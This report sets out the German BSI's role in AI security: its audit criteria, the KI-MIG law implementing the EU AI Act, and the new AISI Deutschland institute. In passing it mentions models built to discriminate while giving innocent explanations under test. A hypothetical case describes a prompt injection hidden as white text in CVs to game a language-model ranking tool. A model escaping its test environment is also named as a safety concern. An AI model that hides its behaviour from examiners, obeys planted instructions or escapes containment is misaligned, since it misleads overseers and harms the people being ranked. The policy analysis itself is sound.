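The June advisory recommended conventional measures: keeping an inventory of all systems, installing updates faster, monitoring logs and testing backups. AI made these measures more urgent, and the BSI could pass them on through its existing channels.

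### Fairness and explainability

The Centre of Excellence lists fairness and non-discrimination among its subjects, but the BSI states in its answers on AIC4 that it has "no mandate to make statements on ethical or moral issues". The catalogue therefore considers bias only where it affects information security. A face recognition system that confuses people from one group more often than others has a security flaw, because an impostor from that group has a better chance of getting past it. If a recruitment program ranks women lower, the harm can be equally real, but an AIC4 audit has no criterion for it unless the bias also affects security.

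Explainability is closer to the agency's core work, because examiners can test a model better when they understand why it reached a decision. The usual methods take a finished model and estimate which parts of the input influenced a particular result, for example which words led it to reject an application.

In its 2025 white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, the BSI questioned whether methods for explaining AI models are reliable enough for assessments and consumer protection. The explanations are estimates, and a provider under examination benefits from one that makes its model look harmless. Researchers have built models that discriminate but produce innocent explanations when someone tests them. Engineers looking for errors in their own models do not have this problem, and the BSI still considers the methods useful for research and for improving models.

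The BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees that work out how to apply the EU AI Act. Its warning is useful because the BSI works on assessment methods itself, and a weak test can give customers more confidence than no test. The paper also limits what the BSI can offer, since examiners who cannot rely on after-the-fact explanations must depend more on testing the model's behaviour and on the provider's documentation.

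### Support for the federal states

Germany's sixteen states run most of the country's public administration, including schools and police forces, and are introducing AI into this work. In 2024 Plattner told the states' digital ministers that the legal framework for lasting support was missing, and proposed making the BSI a central office (Zentralstelle) for IT security. It would advise the states on AI, monitor their networks for attacks, test products for them and coordinate the response to serious incidents.

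Under the Basic Law, the states carry out their own administration, and a federal authority can help them in individual cases but cannot simply take over a permanent task. Article 87 allows federal central offices for certain purposes, such as criminal police work, which is the basis for the BKA's role. IT security is not one of these purposes, so a full central office for IT security would probably need a constitutional amendment, with two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

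No such amendment has passed. The BSI has instead signed cooperation agreements with individual states, which depend on what each state wants and what the agency can spare. The agency had 1,785 posts in total, according to its *Aktuelle Cybersicherheitslage* (2025), but its AI units are small.

Network monitoring has made more progress than AI advice. According to Myra, the Interior Ministry's planned "Cyberdome", a national system against cyberattacks, is to include a detection network across ten states. In June 2026 the ministry had no full concept but expected to finish one by the end of the year, with a cabinet decision to follow.

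Opposition politicians consider this too slow. In GRÜN DIGITAL's *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026), two Green members of the Bundestag called on the government in November to clarify the many overlapping responsibilities for IT security and to strengthen the BSI. A state that wants the agency's help with an AI project still has to arrange it case by case or under its own agreement.

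## The BSI's part in AI Act supervision and the new AI safety institute

Most of the BSI's AI criteria are voluntary for companies, but the EU AI Act of 2024 is binding. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce it, and Germany was almost a year late. The Bundestag passed the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG) on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat approved it on 10 July. It came into force on 29 July, the day after publication, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

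The KI-MIG makes the Federal Network Agency the main enforcer and gives the BSI a supporting role on cybersecurity. The two agencies also form the core of AISI Deutschland, the AI safety and security institute that the government opened a month later.

### The Network Agency leads

Section 2 of the final law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Network Agency responsible for market surveillance, which means checking products already on sale and ordering corrections or withdrawals. There are several exceptions. The financial supervisor BaFin oversees AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, and the authorities that already check products such as medical devices also check the AI in them. The federal states supervise their own public bodies.

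A separate chamber within the Network Agency supervises AI used in policing, border control, the courts and elections. Its members are the agency's president and vice presidents, and they may not take instructions from anyone. The KI-MIG gives the BSI no comparable protection from instructions by its ministry.

The BSI does not appear in section 2 of the law, so it lacks the powers in section 11 to demand documents, inspect business premises or order a recall. Its duties are in sections 3 and 10. The law assigns them to whichever authority Germany names under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, and the BSI performs them until Germany names one.

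This interim status is mostly a formality, because on 15 October 2026 the Bundestag passed the law that names the BSI as that authority (Löw, 2026, *CRA-Gesetz*). Once the law takes effect, the BSI will hold its KI-MIG duties permanently.

### The BSI's duties in the draft and in the law

The BSI described its future duties to the Bundestag's digital committee in March 2026, when the KI-MIG was still a draft. Its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026) called cooperation with the Network Agency the core of the bill. Most of its description also fits the final law.

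| Duty | The BSI's description in March 2026 | The law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected defects | The BSI reports high-risk systems that may have poor cybersecurity | Section 10(2) contains this duty |
| Test requirements | The BSI and the Network Agency write "binding" requirements together | Section 10(2) provides for joint requirements but does not call them binding |
| Coordination centre | The Network Agency's centre can call on the BSI for difficult technical decisions | Section 5 lets the centre involve any federal authority whose area is affected, without naming the BSI |
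| EU standards | The BSI helps to write guidelines, standards and technical specifications | Section 10(3) contains this duty, limited to cybersecurity |
| Biometric systems | The BSI authorises the bodies that assess them | Section 3(2) contains this duty |

The missing word "binding" probably makes little difference between the two agencies, since both must agree on the requirements. It could matter for the other authorities, because the joint requirements are meant for examining high-risk systems in general and the law does not specify whether a state authority may depart from them.

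They do not apply to financial companies. BaFin writes its own test requirements for those companies, but it needs the agreement of both the Network Agency and the BSI. The BSI can therefore block requirements it considers too weak, which gives it more influence than it has over any individual case.

Parliament left section 10 as the government had drafted it. The digital committee's changes, set out in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), slightly strengthened the BSI's position elsewhere. The coordination centre may now set up a federal-state committee on AI that includes the Cyber Resilience Act authority. The digital committee also added two evaluations of the whole arrangement, one due within 18 months of the law's entry into force and the other within three years. For the later evaluation, the government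 must consult the authorities about their money, equipment and staff.

The federal government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), estimated that the BSI would need 13 additional posts, eleven of them in the highest career grade. The 13 posts would cost about €2.5 million a year, including overheads. The Network Agency would need 43 posts.

Thirteen posts would be a large addition to an AI office of about 30 people. However, the draft does not assign them to the AI units and leaves the details to later budget negotiations. The estimate therefore indicates how many posts the government thought the work required, but it is not evidence that the BSI gained new staff.

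### What happens to a suspected defect

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to rank job applications, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to it. A researcher discovers that applicants can get ranked first by hiding an instruction to the model in white text in their CVs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their results by exploiting a vulnerability, so the software may violate the Act.

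The researcher reports the flaw to the BSI. Under section 10(2), the BSI has to inform the responsible market surveillance authority, which for a private company's recruitment software is the Network Agency. If a state ministry used the software to hire its own staff, the authority named in that state's law would be responsible.

The Network Agency then considers whether to act, using the test requirements it has written with the BSI. It can demand the technical documentation, access the software remotely through a programming interface and bring in outside experts. If it confirms the defect, it can order the provider to repair the software or take it off the market.

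If the problem affects other EU countries, the Network Agency has to inform the European Commission and the other member states through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which forwards such notices. The agency also has to tell the BSI the result of its examination.

Section 10 sets no deadline for the examination and gives the BSI no way to challenge the result. The BSI would still have its older powers, such as warning the public about the flaw.

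Its new powers under the Cyber Resilience Act would not help much here. According to Löw, the BSI will be able to test digital products, demand repairs, impose fines and have unsafe products removed from the market. Most of the Act's obligations for manufacturers apply from 11 December 2027. But Article 52 of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves products that are also high-risk AI systems to the AI Act's authorities. The BSI could have an insecure router taken off the market, but would depend on the Network Agency to act against the recruitment software.

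The planned spending also reflects this difference. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the draft law before the Bundestag set aside €10 million in one-off costs, mainly for a test environment, and €8.1 million a year, mainly for outside contractors who help with market surveillance.

The division of labour is convenient for providers, who deal with one authority for all their obligations under the AI Act, but the agency with the most experience of attacks on AI cannot act on what it finds. The BSI did not object to this in March and asked only that the two systems of market surveillance fit together smoothly.

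### Authorising the testers of biometric systems

The BSI has the most authority over biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Where the AI Act requires an independent assessment of such a system, a private body carries it out, and the BSI, as the notifying authority, decides whether that body may do this work.

The national accreditation body, DAkkS, first evaluates the applicant's competence. If the applicant meets the requirements, the BSI authorises it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects. The BSI can set a time limit, attach conditions or reserve the right to revoke the authorisation, while DAkkS continues to monitor the authorised body's work.

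The private assessment body issues its certificates without the final review that BSI officials carry out in product certification, but the BSI does learn the results. Assessment bodies must tell the notifying authority which certificates they have issued, refused or withdrawn, and they can be fined up to €50,000 under the KI-MIG if they fail to do so.

### Mythos and the decision to found an institute

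The AI Act mainly covers products on the European market. In spring 2026 the German government faced a different problem when the BSI could not examine Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, for itself. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the idea of a German AI institute then gained wider attention during a debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial system.

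On 8 June the National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found the institute. It is meant to pool Germany's capacity to analyse the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

Mythos explains the timing of the decision better than the idea for the institute. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany had already promised to support such institutes, and Britain already had one. The most detailed account of the German plans, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. It points out that more than two years passed between the promise in Seoul and the decision in Berlin.

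They also note that the council seems to have been thinking mainly of cybersecurity. Bitkom's reaction, *Bitkom zum KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026), still used the name "AI Security Institute", without the word "safety".

### A virtual institute in Berlin

The institute opened on 31 August "without a photo call" or any ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) reported that its motto is that AI must remain controllable.

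In its first phase, AISI Deutschland is a virtual body under the Interior and Digital Ministries that relies on existing staff and equipment at the BSI and the Network Agency. The BSI covers security (protection against attacks and misuse), and the Network Agency covers safety (protection against harm from a model's own behaviour).

Security and safety are hard to separate in advanced models. A criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network is a security matter, and a model breaking out of its test environment without being asked to is a safety matter, but investigators need to understand the same hacking techniques in both cases. The BSI has studied attacks that target or use AI for years, whereas the Network Agency's AI role is new. In practice, the BSI may therefore have to contribute to both security and safety work.

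The BSI and the Network Agency also answer to different ministries on AI, since the Digital Ministry supervises the part of the Network Agency that enforces the AI Act. If they disagreed about a model, neither ministry could settle the disagreement alone.

By early December 2026 the government had not announced a budget, staff number or director for the institute, and the institute had not published an evaluation of any model. Its only known work was preparatory. In early August a spokesperson for the Digital Ministry said the core team was already operating and had begun exchanges with partner institutes in France and Britain. The team was also in contact with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

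The government plans a second phase with more staff and a wider range of subjects. The institute would then assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and share security findings with companies and civil society. Under many proposals, it would also study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and the possibility that humans lose control of AI systems.

It is also unclear which models the institute will examine. Pralle and colleagues argue against limiting it to the general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as posing a systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes could help someone design a dangerous pathogen without falling into that class. But they warn that too broad a definition would overstretch the institute.

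The institute's location may also change. The government chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries. Saarland had campaigned for Saarbrücken, and its premier, Anke Rehlinger, had offered to cover the rent for a time. The state intends to try again in the second phase. Moving to Saarbrücken would put the institute next to the BSI's AI units, but an institute that mainly advises the government, sometimes with classified material, has good reason to stay in Berlin.

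### Should regulators run the institute?

Bitkom and other interest groups want the institute to be clearly separate from the BSI and the Network Agency. No German law requires a company such as Anthropic to give the institute a model before releasing it, so the institute depends on voluntary cooperation. A company that shares an unreleased model reveals the model's weaknesses, and may hesitate to do so if the testers work for an agency that can impose fines.

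Pralle and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. A developer tells the institute about a problem with its model, and the Network Agency learns of it through its staff at the institute. The agency cannot enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models itself, but it can ask the European Commission to do so if this is necessary for the agency's own market surveillance. The developer's disclosure would then have led to an investigation.

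Section 9 of the KI-MIG adds to this concern. It allows the authorities to exchange trade secrets when strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act, and to use them in their proceedings. It contains no exception for information that an agency receives through its work for the institute.

The BSI has tried to reassure developers by stating that the institute is not designed to carry out regulatory or market surveillance activities, according to Pralle and colleagues. They consider this promising but recommend further steps, such as having the institute share with the two agencies only general findings that do not concern a particular developer.

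That recommendation is hard to follow while the two agencies make up the institute. The BSI's statement describes the institute's purpose but does not stop an employee from using the same knowledge in another role. A legal ban on such use, or at least separate teams, would give developers more certainty.

Separating the institute from the regulators would not guarantee it access to unreleased models, however. Britain's institute is separate and has £66 million a year and priority access to computing power, but it has reportedly still had difficulty obtaining models before their release. Developers also have commercial and security reasons not to share them.

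### The case for a state-owned company

Pralle and colleagues suggest turning the institute into a limited liability company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which funds high-risk technology projects and is governed by its own law.

The main advantage concerns pay. Federally funded bodies normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND's law lets the company decide on exceptions itself where there are compelling reasons. Bitkom wants a similar rule for the AI institute, which competes for staff with the companies whose models it is supposed to test. Britain's institute pays more than the rest of the civil service.

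A company could also use its money more flexibly. Federal authorities generally have to spend their funds within the budget year, but SPRIND may carry over 30 per cent of its annual allocation and spend it as needs change. The same freedom would help an institute that has to examine a new model at short notice. Most German proposals for the institute's annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, which is close to the British figure and many times the estimated cost of the BSI's new KI-MIG duties.

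The legal form alone would achieve none of this. Parliament would have to grant the exceptions on pay and budgeting, and it is unclear whether parliament could give similar freedoms to a public authority. A company would also not be independent of the government, which as sole owner would appoint the director and could issue instructions. It would, however, be separate from the two regulators, as long as its staff no longer worked for them.

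The government had not chosen a legal form for the new AI safety institute by July 2026, when it told parliament that it could not yet give details. The delay leaves developers unsure whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or with a body that might later gain regulatory powers.

### Does Germany need a new body beside the BSI?

The alternative to a separate institute is to expand the BSI. The BSI's AI work partly overlaps with the institute's tasks, but the agency could not test Mythos when testing was needed. An AI-generated summary on Die Zeit's website is therefore only partly correct in stating that the BSI had previously carried out those tasks.

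If the institute deals only with cybersecurity, much of its work will overlap with the BSI's. Germany would then have two bodies looking for the same few specialists, and it could have spent the money on the BSI's existing units and on access to models.

The case for a new body is stronger if the institute also studies biological weapons and loss of control. These dangers go well beyond information security, and the BSI has no mandate or track record in assessing pathogens. An independent institute could also promise developers confidentiality, which a supervisory authority cannot easily do. Both advantages depend on the second phase, for which the government has announced no date or budget.
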